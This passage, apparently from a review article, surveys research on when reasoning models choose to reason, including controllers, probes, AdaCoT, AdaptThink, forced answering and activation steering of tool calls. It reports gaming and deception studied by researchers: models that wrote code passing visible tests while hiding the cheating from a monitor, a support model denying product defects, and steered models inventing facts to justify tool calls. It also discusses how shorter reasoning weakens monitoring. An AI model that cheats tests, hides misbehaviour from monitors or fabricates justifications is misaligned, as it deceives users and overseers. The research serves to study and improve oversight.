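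Another 256 tokens of reasoning fixed 26.6% of Qwen3-8B's current answers that were wrong and made 1.4% of the right ones wrong. For a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 18.9% and 1.9%. Whether a model can fix an error depends on how much more reasoning it gets. In a smaller test with Qwen3-8B, 128 extra tokens fixed 19% of wrong answers and 512 fixed 36%.

If $q$ is the probability that the current answer is wrong, $r$ the probability that more reasoning would fix a wrong answer, $d$ the probability that it would spoil a right one, and $L$ the cost in tokens, the expected gain per token is

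$$V = \frac{q\,r - (1-q)\,d}{L}.$$

Suppose two answers are each 50% likely to be wrong, and $d$ is 0.02 for both. If $r$ is 0.6 for one and 0.05 for the other, the expected gains before dividing by cost are 0.29 and 0.015. A confidence score that measures only $q$ would treat the two answers alike.

Chu and colleagues then tested whether this matters in practice by having controllers divide a shared token budget among 372 problems. One controller predicted only $q$ and used average values for $r$ and $d$. Compared with giving every problem equal turns, it raised accuracy, averaged as the budget was used, by 1.78% for Qwen3-8B and 1.55% for the distilled model.

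A second controller also predicted $r$ and $d$ for each answer. It did 0.69% worse than the simpler controller for Qwen3-8B and 0.05% better for the distilled model, and chance could explain either difference. A third controller, which predicted the expected gain directly, gave a reliable improvement of 0.70% for the distilled model and none for Qwen3-8B. The second and third controllers both did worse than the simple one when the team applied them to a Llama model without retraining them.

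This wasn't because fixability is random. If three fresh continuations from a given point corrected an error, the fourth usually did too. The controllers could also partly predict fixability. Given one wrong answer that at least one of the four continuations fixed and another that none did, they ranked the fixable one higher about 77% of the time. But they were better at telling wrong answers from right ones (88% for Qwen3-8B and 84% for the distilled model), and knowing that an answer was probably wrong already gave them most of the possible benefit.

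A possible explanation, given these rates, is that reasoning rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one, so continuing raises expected accuracy for Qwen3-8B whenever the current answer has more than about a 5% chance of being wrong (0.014 / (0.266 + 0.014)). Predicting the effect of reasoning should matter more on tasks where it spoils more right answers, such as the TriviaQA quiz questions. Chu and colleagues tested only maths, and only after the model had begun to reason.

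The distinction also separates the two ICLR methods. Sonata gives more reasoning to questions on which the model's answers disagree, while DiffAdapt gives less to questions on which the model often fails, and many questions belong to both groups. DiffAdapt's rule is based on the assumption that failure means reasoning won't help, but a problem that Qwen3-4B solves in six attempts out of ten still counts as Hard. In Liu and colleagues' own tests on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, Qwen3-4B scored 40.0% when they treated every problem as Hard, compared with 53.3% when they treated them all as Normal.

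### Whose knowledge a probe finds

The full title of Li, Hou and colleagues' paper on Sonata says that large language models "know when to think in latent space". Whether that description is fair depends on what a successful probe shows.

Of these measures, stated confidence is the closest to what people ordinarily mean by self-knowledge, because the model itself expresses it. Margin and perplexity come from probabilities that the model computes anyway, but a separate program has to read them and compare them with a threshold. A probe is also separate from the model, and researchers must train it on examples they have labelled. It can find information that the model never uses.

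The probe may add some computation of its own. When Liu and colleagues replaced their two-layer probe with a linear one, DiffAdapt's average accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell from 70.9% to 67.7%. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so part of the method's performance depends on the more complex combinations that the two-layer probe learned.

What the probe learns to predict matters too. In *DyCon*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to activations at the end of each reasoning step, and found that it accurately predicted difficulty on new problems. They conclude that reasoning models have "latent knowledge" of how difficulty changes as they work. But they measured difficulty by the number of tokens the model had left to write, which isn't the same as the number it needed. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview gave its first solution to 2 + 3 after 39 tokens, then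 wrote another 862. A perfect probe of this kind would have predicted all 862 at the point of that first solution.

Tu and colleagues' probe was still useful for shortening reasoning. When it indicated that little difficulty remained, they made words that signal reflection less likely. This shortened the distilled 7B model's reasoning by 16–39% on six maths tests without lowering accuracy. An earlier method, which suppresses such words all the time, cut the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 40.0%, while the probe-guided version scored 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the scores are rough, but the same pattern appeared on the 2025 AIME. The model's activations contained information that could have saved tokens, but the model didn't use it that way until the researchers intervened.

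A probe might also be detecting only features of the question. Long problems full of algebra are hard for most models, and a probe could learn to recognise them without picking up anything about this model's abilities. Researchers could check by training the same kind of probe to predict this model's errors from a different model's activations, or from the text of the question alone. If those probes did equally well, the model's own activations would contain no special information about its limits. If the probe trained on its own activations did better, especially on questions that one model can answer and another can't, the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger.

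## Training a model to choose when to reason

Confidence gates and probes leave the choice to a separate program, which reads a signal from the model and switches reasoning on or off. A developer can instead train the model to choose, by rewarding it for reasoning only where that seems worth the extra computation. Whether the trained model reasons when it needs to depends largely on how the reward defines need.

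### How AdaCoT learns to skip reasoning

In *AdaCoT*, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one of ByteDance's internal language models this way. A second model first labelled each training query as either likely to benefit from reasoning or suitable for a direct answer. It followed written principles about factors such as the query's complexity, its subject and the depth of reasoning it required.

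Fine-tuning on example responses then taught the model two formats. Each example had a marked block before the answer, which contained reasoning if the label called for it and was empty otherwise. About 67% of the examples contained reasoning.

Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, the first on maths problems with checkable answers and the second on general queries. In the second round, the reward for a response was

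$$R = R_{\text{base}} - \alpha_1 P_{\text{miss}} - \alpha_2 P_{\text{over}} - \gamma P_{\text{fmt}}.$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ scores the quality of the response. Each $P$ is 1 if the response has a particular fault and 0 otherwise. The three faults are skipping reasoning that was needed, reasoning when it wasn't needed, and getting the format wrong. The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\gamma$ set the size of the penalty for each fault.

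Fine-tuning had taught the model to choose when to reason, but the maths round of training nearly removed that ability. Reasoning helps on almost every maths problem, so training keeps strengthening the decision to reason until the model reasons about everything. Lou and colleagues call this decision boundary collapse, and it can also produce the opposite result, a model that never reasons. They tested for it with 1,000 everyday prompts, about half of them labelled as needing reasoning. After an ordinary maths round, the model reasoned on nearly all 1,000 prompts, so its choices matched the labels only 50.6% of the time.

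The model chooses whether to reason with one token, the first inside the reasoning block. If that token closes the block, the model skips reasoning. As a remedy, Lou and colleagues left this token out of the calculation that updates the model during the maths round, a method they call selective loss masking. Training could then improve the reasoning without directly rewarding the decision to start it. The model matched the labels 79.5% of the time before this version of the round and 81.3% after it.

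### How the penalties move the boundary

Suppose the model's best estimate is that a query has probability $p$ of carrying the label "needs reasoning", and that reasoning wouldn't change the quality of the answer. Skipping has an expected cost of $\alpha_1 p$, and reasoning has an expected cost of $\alpha_2(1-p)$. The two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2},$$

and above that point reasoning pays. With $\alpha_1 = 0.2$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.3$, the model should reason when $p$ is above 0.6. If reasoning also raised the base reward by 0.1, the threshold would fall to (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4.

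Lou and colleagues trained four versions with different penalties and tested them on 15 public benchmarks and the everyday prompts. The table also lists the break-even point for each version.

| Penalty for skipping | Penalty for needless reasoning | Break-even $p^*$ | Benchmarks: used reasoning (%) | Benchmarks: average score | Everyday prompts: matched label (%) | Everyday prompts labelled as needing reasoning: used it (%) |
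|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 43.1 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 53.3 | 62.8 | 81.6 | 80.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 65.4 | 64.3 | 80.9 | 71.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 67.7 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 37.0 |

On the benchmarks, the versions reasoned more often as the break-even point fell, as the calculation predicts, but they didn't follow this pattern on everyday prompts. The last version had the strongest incentive to reason, yet it skipped reasoning on 63% of the everyday prompts labeled as needing it. Lou and colleagues present the penalties as a way to fine-tune when the model reasons. These results support that claim for benchmark questions but not for ordinary use.

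A version that always reasoned scored 65.0 on the benchmarks, and one that never did scored 47.7. Reasoning on a random 53.3% of questions would score about 56.9. The second version in the table scored 62.8 while reasoning on the same share of questions, so its choices were much better than random. But the benchmarks range from competition maths to short factual questions, and a model could beat the random mix just by recognising maths questions and reasoning on those.

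When a system prompt told the same version to reason every time, it scored 65.3, which was 2.5 points higher than when it chose whether to reason. It had therefore kept its ability to reason, and skipping reasoning had lowered its score.

On real traffic, this version reasoned in 3.18% of responses on mobile devices and 12.5% on PCs, and its responses were about 70% shorter than those of the version that always reasoned. These figures don't show how many of the responses without reasoning would have been better with it.

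The 81.6% match on everyday prompts has a similar limit, because it measures agreement with written principles. Nobody compared the model's answers with and without reasoning to decide which prompts needed it. Lou and colleagues used principles because it is hard to assess what the option not taken would have gained, and hard to measure lost quality on subjective tasks. But their labels ignore which model is answering. They acknowledge that the best policy depends on the base model and would need recalibrating for a new one.

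Lou and colleagues also tried having the fine-tuned model write a short assessment, such as "This is a straightforward question", before either reasoning or answering. This raised agreement with the labels from 79.5% to 85.8%. It would also have given a monitor a record of the model's choice on every query, even when the model skipped reasoning. They left it out of later training because the extra sentence would add too much overhead on traffic where the model rarely reasons.

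### AdaptThink's comparison of the two modes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, base the reward on the comparison that AdaCoT avoids. This is the method that, in OptimalThinkingBench, cut thinking on easy questions without losing accuracy on hard ones. A response gets 1 point if it's correct, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if it skips the thinking block. From this the method subtracts the original model's average score on the problem. Skipping wins when

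$$\text{accuracy without thinking} + \delta > \text{accuracy with thinking},$$

provided the left side also exceeds the original model's accuracy.

Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time without thinking and 74% with it. A bonus of 0.05 for skipping the thinking makes skipping the better choice (an expected reward of 0.75 against 0.74), but a bonus of 0.02 doesn't (0.72 against 0.74). The bonus is the same whether skipping saves 100 tokens or 10,000, so the trade-off with accuracy doesn't reflect how many tokens are saved on each problem.

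This training began with the opposite problem to AdaCoT's, because the original model always thought and would never have produced a direct response to reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of all attempts to skip the thinking block and the other half to open it with a word such as "Alright". They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 maths problems. The table shows how the bonus changed the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The three test sets cover grade-school problems (GSM8K), high-school competition problems (MATH500) and much harder competition problems (AIME).

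| Bonus $\delta$ | Skipped thinking: GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change in average length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.4 | 50.0 | 0.2 | +5.5 | −32.8 |
| 0.02 | 75.7 | 62.6 | 21.3 | +2.9 | −38.6 |
| 0.05 | 86.9 | 76.8 | 40.4 | +2.4 | −53.0 |
| 0.1 | 91.7 | 90.4 | 83.5 | −0.5 | −64.5 |

At these four settings, the model skipped thinking more often on easier sets. At two other settings (0.01 and 0.075), it skipped more often on MATH500 than on GSM8K, though still least often on AIME. The gap between easy and hard sets was larger for the 7-billion-parameter model, which skipped thinking on 99.6% of GSM8K problems and 6.3% of AIME attempts with a bonus of 0.05. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret, because the training also rewarded correct answers and could have improved the model's maths both with and without thinking.

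Zhang and colleagues also tried imitation, which worked less well. They fine-tuned the small model on correct responses from whichever mode had done better on each problem. The resulting model skipped thinking on 21.0% of AIME attempts but only 8.8% of GSM8K problems, although GSM8K is easier.

As in OptimalThinkingBench, a model can leave its thinking block empty and still reason in the reply. On GSM8K, the original models' replies without thinking averaged about 280 tokens. Training with a large bonus may also move reasoning from the block into the reply. At a bonus of 0.1, the small model skipped thinking on 83.5% of AIME attempts, but its responses still averaged 5,301 tokens. Even if all the remaining attempts had used the full limit of about 16,000 tokens, the replies without thinking would have averaged more than 3,000, compared with 2,190 for the original model. A monitor could still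 read that reasoning, but counting empty thinking blocks would overstate how often the model answered without reasoning.

### Evidence that the choice tracks need

AdaCoT and AdaptThink both broadly pass the weak test of reasoning more on harder sets of questions. But a harder question does not always need more reasoning, because some questions are too hard for reasoning to help. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined this by sampling 64 responses to each maths question from three small Qwen3 models and checking whether shorter or longer attempts at the same question were more often correct.

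The length of an attempt made a clear difference mainly on questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On these, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct attempts, or slightly below it, and fell when attempts were shorter or longer than that. Accuracy on easy questions stayed high at almost any length, and longer attempts raised it little on the hardest ones.

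Part of this pattern follows from the method. If a model nearly always solves a question, the length of its attempts can make little difference to accuracy. Because He and colleagues measured length relative to the correct attempts, accuracy will peak near the average length of those attempts whenever wrong attempts vary more in length, whatever the reason. A model may also write more because it is already going wrong. The finding undermines the common rule that harder questions should get more tokens, but it doesn't show that a different length would have changed the answer.

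He and colleagues also trained models with a simple reward based on length. When the reward favoured short responses, Qwen3-4B's reasoning got shorter at first and then longer again, mostly because its wrong answers got longer. They suspect that the pressure to be brief damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. When the reward favoured long responses, the extra text late in training tended to be repetitive.

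Their alternative, CARE, samples 16 responses to a question and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It rewards length if the longer half did better, penalises it if the shorter half did, and ignores it if they tied. Checks by He and colleagues on the stability of this signal imply that the halves tied in about three quarters or more of the training comparisons.

With CARE, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 52.7% to 57.4%, and its responses shrank from 11,078 tokens to 6,907. Training that rewarded only correct answers, under the same length limit, raised accuracy to 54.8% and cut responses to 7,767 tokens, so about four-fifths of the reduction in length did not require a length reward.

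Training can also produce a model that hardly adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. In *m2sv*, Shin, Buriek and Molybog (2026) showed models a map of a road junction and a street-level photo taken there, and asked which way the camera was facing. They sorted 200 items into easy, medium and hard by how long people took to answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote more at each higher level of difficulty. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on worked examples from another Gemini model, wrote short reasoning of almost the same length at all three levels. Further training with reinforcement learning didn't change this.

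Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 34.3% to 39.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 43.9%. Shin and colleagues conclude that answering accurately and adjusting reasoning length are separate abilities. This fits the earlier finding that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate while their reasoning length matched human response times less well. In this case, though, training didn't remove a good match, because the original 8B model's reasoning was long and showed no consistent trend in length. Guessing would score about 31%, so many items may also have been too hard for more reasoning to help.

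### How current commercial models choose

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company's current Claude models decide whether to reason based on how complex a request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. A simple factual question may get a reply with no reasoning, even when thinking is on. The effort setting affects how often Claude reasons. At low effort, it skips reasoning on simple tasks. At medium, it may skip reasoning on simple queries. At high, it almost always reasons, and at the two settings above high, it always does.

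Anthropic's *Effort* describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Most Claude models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 defaults to medium. Developers can also discourage reasoning on a particular turn by adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to the message. Anthropic advises testing such instructions on real traffic because small changes in phrasing can alter their effect.

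Developers can't turn thinking off for Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. The model still chooses when to reason, so it may not do so every time. In the computer-use tests described earlier, Claude Opus 5 wrote no reasoning before about three-quarters of its actions at high effort. This can be consistent with Anthropic's description of "almost always" reasoning, which refers to whole requests, since a single request can involve many actions. The per-action figure is the relevant one for a monitor that checks individual actions.

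OpenAI describes a similar arrangement in *Reasoning models*, a guide written around GPT-5.5. The effort setting guides how much the model thinks, and at any setting the model uses fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Some models have a "none" setting, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only low, medium, high, xhigh and max for that model. OpenAI lists the same five for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, with medium as the default.

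For Gemini, the measurements are mixed, since reasoning length rose steadily with difficulty on the street photos but not on OckBench.

Anthropic and OpenAI report how many reasoning tokens a response used but don't return the reasoning. Developers can ask for a summary. For Anthropic's models, a different model writes it, and Claude 5 and later models return none by default. A developer can therefore tell whether Claude reasoned and roughly how much, but must rely on another model's account of what the reasoning contained. Some Claude models may also refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in the reply.

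When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it made Claude's raw reasoning visible, partly so that people could understand and check Claude's answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, but Anthropic moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models.

OpenAI gives a sample summary of a model's reasoning about the question "What is the capital of France?", with reasoning effort set to low. The summary's first sentence gives the answer, Paris. The model then considers adding a hint of the city's charm and settles on a short reply, so it deliberates only about how to phrase the answer.

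### What shorter reasoning costs a monitor

The rewards described so far are for correct answers and for using less text or less reasoning. They don't encourage a model to keep text that would help a monitor but isn't needed for the answer. To measure what is lost, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a penalty on length, then had another model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage of the steps the answer needs. Their monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so reasoning that does badly on either gets a low score.

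On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. It fell from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems and from 3.96 to 3.87 on MMLU-Pro. These losses are modest, but the score kept falling as training continued. The score measures how complete the reasoning looks to a judge, not how many misdeeds a monitor would miss.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to reverse the loss with further training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. For each prompt, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward for the $i$-th pair is

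$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_i}{\bar{p}_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the output after its own reasoning, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average probability of that same output after each of the pieces of reasoning, and $L_i$ is the output's length in tokens.

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning that preceded it and 0.1 after a second piece of reasoning, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is zero, and a reader learns nothing about the answer from seeing which reasoning the model wrote.

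The method has two safeguards. It stops rewarding improvements among the most informative quarter of the reasoning, so training focuses on the rest. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, so the model can't easily raise its reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. Training doesn't involve a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular one.

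After this training, the compressed model recovered 56% of its lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the token savings. On MMLU-Pro, it recovered 42% and kept 82%. The result was worse on AIME, where it recovered 24% of the lost monitorability but gave up about 28% of the savings, which is no better than a proportional exchange of one for the other.

Anwar and colleagues also retrained two models whose reasoning hid misbehaviour. One had learned to write code that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating before the training and 37.4% after, with few false alarms. The other was a customer-support model that denied product defects. The monitor caught 39.5% of its deceptive replies before the training and 93.1% after.

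Both models also misbehaved much less. The coding model's cheating fell from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, and the support model's denials fell from 55.6% of the cases with a defect to 24.5%. The training therefore changed what the models did as well as what they revealed. That's welcome in these cases, but it means the method isn't simply uncovering reasons the models already had.

The evidence that training can improve a model beyond its starting point comes mainly from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Two monitors read part of the model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether its response would be safe. After training, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) was 3 to 11 percentage points higher across three benchmarks.

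A further test measured whether any passage in the reasoning noticeably changed the probability of the model's final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, 41.9% of the uncompressed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning traces contained such a passage. The training raised this to at most 45.5%, a difference small enough to be chance, while the average trace grew from 71 sentences to 115. A reader would therefore have more text to check without much more assurance that it affected the answer.

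Anwar and colleagues deliberately induced the failures they repaired, and they leave open whether the gains would survive later training or carry over to failures that arise naturally in stronger models. Their reward also depends on comparing pieces of written reasoning. If a model has learned to skip reasoning on a query, as AdaCoT did on most mobile traffic, every attempt has the same empty reasoning block and the reward is zero.

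## Answers and decisions settled before the written reasoning ends

A model may keep writing out its reasoning long after its answer has stopped changing. Researchers look for the point where the answer settles by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, a method called forced answering. The method began as a test of whether written reasoning is faithful, and Caldarella's and Chu's teams later used it to measure how often further reasoning corrects an answer or makes it wrong.

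### The first forced answers

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected reasoning from a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged only four sentences. They asked the model for an answer when it was given none of the reasoning, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the answer is the same however little of the reasoning the model is given, the reasoning is probably post-hoc rationalisation, written to support an answer the model had already reached.

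The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, where accuracy rose from 28% to 43%. Answers to logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam depended on the reasoning second most, but accuracy there rose by only one percentage point, so the reasoning evidently changed many answers without making many more of them right.

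Larger models usually depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Larger models also depended less on their reasoning in addition problems, and models of each size depended less on it when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

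### Three ways to read an answer early

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answering with two other methods on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two tests with four options per question. Many questions in MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, need only recall, while the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps.

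At each point in the reasoning, every method tried to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Forced answering prompted the model to answer immediately. A probe predicted the answer from the activations up to that point. It pooled information from the whole text so far, because probes that read a single token did little better than guessing. The probes in the earlier work on confidence estimated difficulty, not the answer. A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model had settled on, or replied that the text did not yet indicate one.

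On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

One of the easier questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing out deliberation after it is internally confident of its answer.

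### The performativity rate

To compare tests and models, the team measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. The performativity rate is the difference between the average slopes:

$$\text{rate} = \left|\,\text{slope}_{\text{probe}} - \text{slope}_{\text{monitor}}\,\right|.$$

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% between the start and end of the reasoning, and the monitor's rises from 45% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.40. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the rate is zero, because the answer becomes predictable from the text as fast as from the activations. The same calculation works with forced answers in place of the probe.

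| Model | Questions | Rate, probe against monitor | Rate, forced answers against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 roughly measures how much the monitor caught up with the probe, not the share of R1's reasoning that was performative. A monitor that trailed the probe by the same amount throughout would produce a rate of zero, so the accuracy at the start also matters.

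R1's rate differs sharply between the two tests, but GPT-OSS-120B's rate on the hard questions is still more than half its rate on the easy ones. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote fewer steps, which makes its slopes noisier. In both models, part of the gap may exist because the monitor could decline to name an answer and the probe could not. The gap shows that the text had not yet indicated the answer, which doesn't mean that it pointed to a different one.

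The team also tested four smaller models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux. At the start of the reasoning, the probe predicted R1's answers more accurately than those of the smaller models. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models depend less on their reasoning. But size may not be the only cause, because the small models learned by imitating R1's text and the three middle sizes gave almost the same results.

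### Backtracking and stopping early

If a model deliberates for show, it may also write phrases like "wait" for show. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark each step in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation. In the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, 2.0% of steps contained one of these, compared with 4.5% in the rest.

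In a response of 50 steps, the counts imply an average of one of these turns when the probe was confident throughout and just over two when it wasn't. The team concludes that the turns reflect real uncertainty and writes in its summary that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot, but the counts support a weaker claim. A reader can't tell much from a single "wait".

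Turns in the written reasoning, such as reconsiderations, also don't reliably coincide with changes inside the model. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's confidence as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS-120B the turns tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed a good deal when the team varied the number of steps or the size of shift it counted.

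The probe's confidence matched its accuracy closely enough for a program to use that confidence to decide when to stop the reasoning. With R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's headline figures are savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy.

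R1 could do without half its tokens on GPQA-Diamond, even though its performativity rate there was close to zero. These findings are compatible because the rate depends on whether the text reveals the answer as early as the activations do. If R1 states its answer as soon as it has one and then checks it for another page, the rate stays low. The extra page may be over-reasoning, but it doesn't conceal the answer.

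### Where the answer stops changing

To measure how much reasoning comes after a model has settled on its answer, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. On average across four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens after the last change.

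These averages hide large differences between tasks. They also depend on smoothing, which ignores a new answer unless it lasts for several sentences.

| Task | Qwen3-4B: answer never changed (%) | After smoothing (%) | Qwen3-4B: changes per response | After smoothing | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort: answer never changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 67.0 | 3.59 | 0.61 | 56.1 |
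| Maths with numerical answers | 19.4 | 23.5 | 7.15 | 1.64 | 9.9 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 63.0 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 74.7 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 98.8 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 87.3 |

Most answers to maths problems changed during the reasoning, often several times, but choices of tool almost never did. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, 32–67% of the reasoning still came after the last change of answer.

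Only the finished response shows which change of answer was the last, so Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the current answer would be the final one. Using the probe with Qwen3-4B saved about 500 tokens per question on the maths and multiple-choice tasks and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied reasoning that the model did need. They left out responses where the model was already right without reasoning, and kept only those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. After each sentence $i$, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise,

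$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

If the confidence after five successive sentences is 0.30, 0.35, 0.33, 0.92 and 0.94, the boundary is the fourth sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged at one sentence rather than gradually.

A Gemma model often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often had a different interim answer, with an average confidence of 0.69, which it later dropped. Separate attempts at the same maths problem tended to go through the same interim answers, which suggests that these answers were real stages in solving it.

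The team then changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition maths by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and deleted everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

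Changing half of the numbers in the later steps altered the answer in 28% of runs, so Scalena and colleagues go too far in calling those steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. The comparison is also uneven, because the model had only damaged text to work from in one condition but still had an intact passage that was enough to produce the answer in the other.

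Neither condition tests whether checking works. To test that, researchers would have to plant an error before the boundary, let the model continue, and see whether it catches the error in the later steps. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating these steps as useless, since they may affect the model's confidence or help it with a follow-up question.

### From answers to actions

Safety researchers usually care more about what a model does than about which option it picks on an exam. One simple action is a tool call, where the model uses an outside program such as a weather service. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for the decision to call a tool in the activations of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. It used two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, on which the right response is sometimes to call a tool and sometimes not.

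A linear probe was used to predict whether the model would call a tool, based on the activations just before the first reasoning token. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case with a tool call above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. Its performance dipped when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end.

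The early probe result matched the result at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model changed its decision or the early probe was wrong. The early signal may also reflect something other than a decision. Some When2Call items may offer no tools, and a probe could detect this, or features of the request that make a tool call likely, before the model has decided anything.

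Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. The team averaged the activations that came before tool calls, subtracted the average for the other responses, and added a multiple of the difference $v$ to the model's activations $h$ as it read the prompt and wrote:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that these pushes flipped the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the results for the strongest push, and each figure is based on 100 examples.

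| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented (%) | Tool calls induced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A push of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

The reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Normally, the model explains that it can't play songs. After the push, it notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, reasons that the user might still want to use it, and sets the volume to 100.

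Two other models classified how the reasoning had changed. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the induced tool calls. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument. Pushing a model away from a tool call usually made its reasoning longer and more hesitant. One model decided against searching for a hair salon because the user had named a city but not a state.

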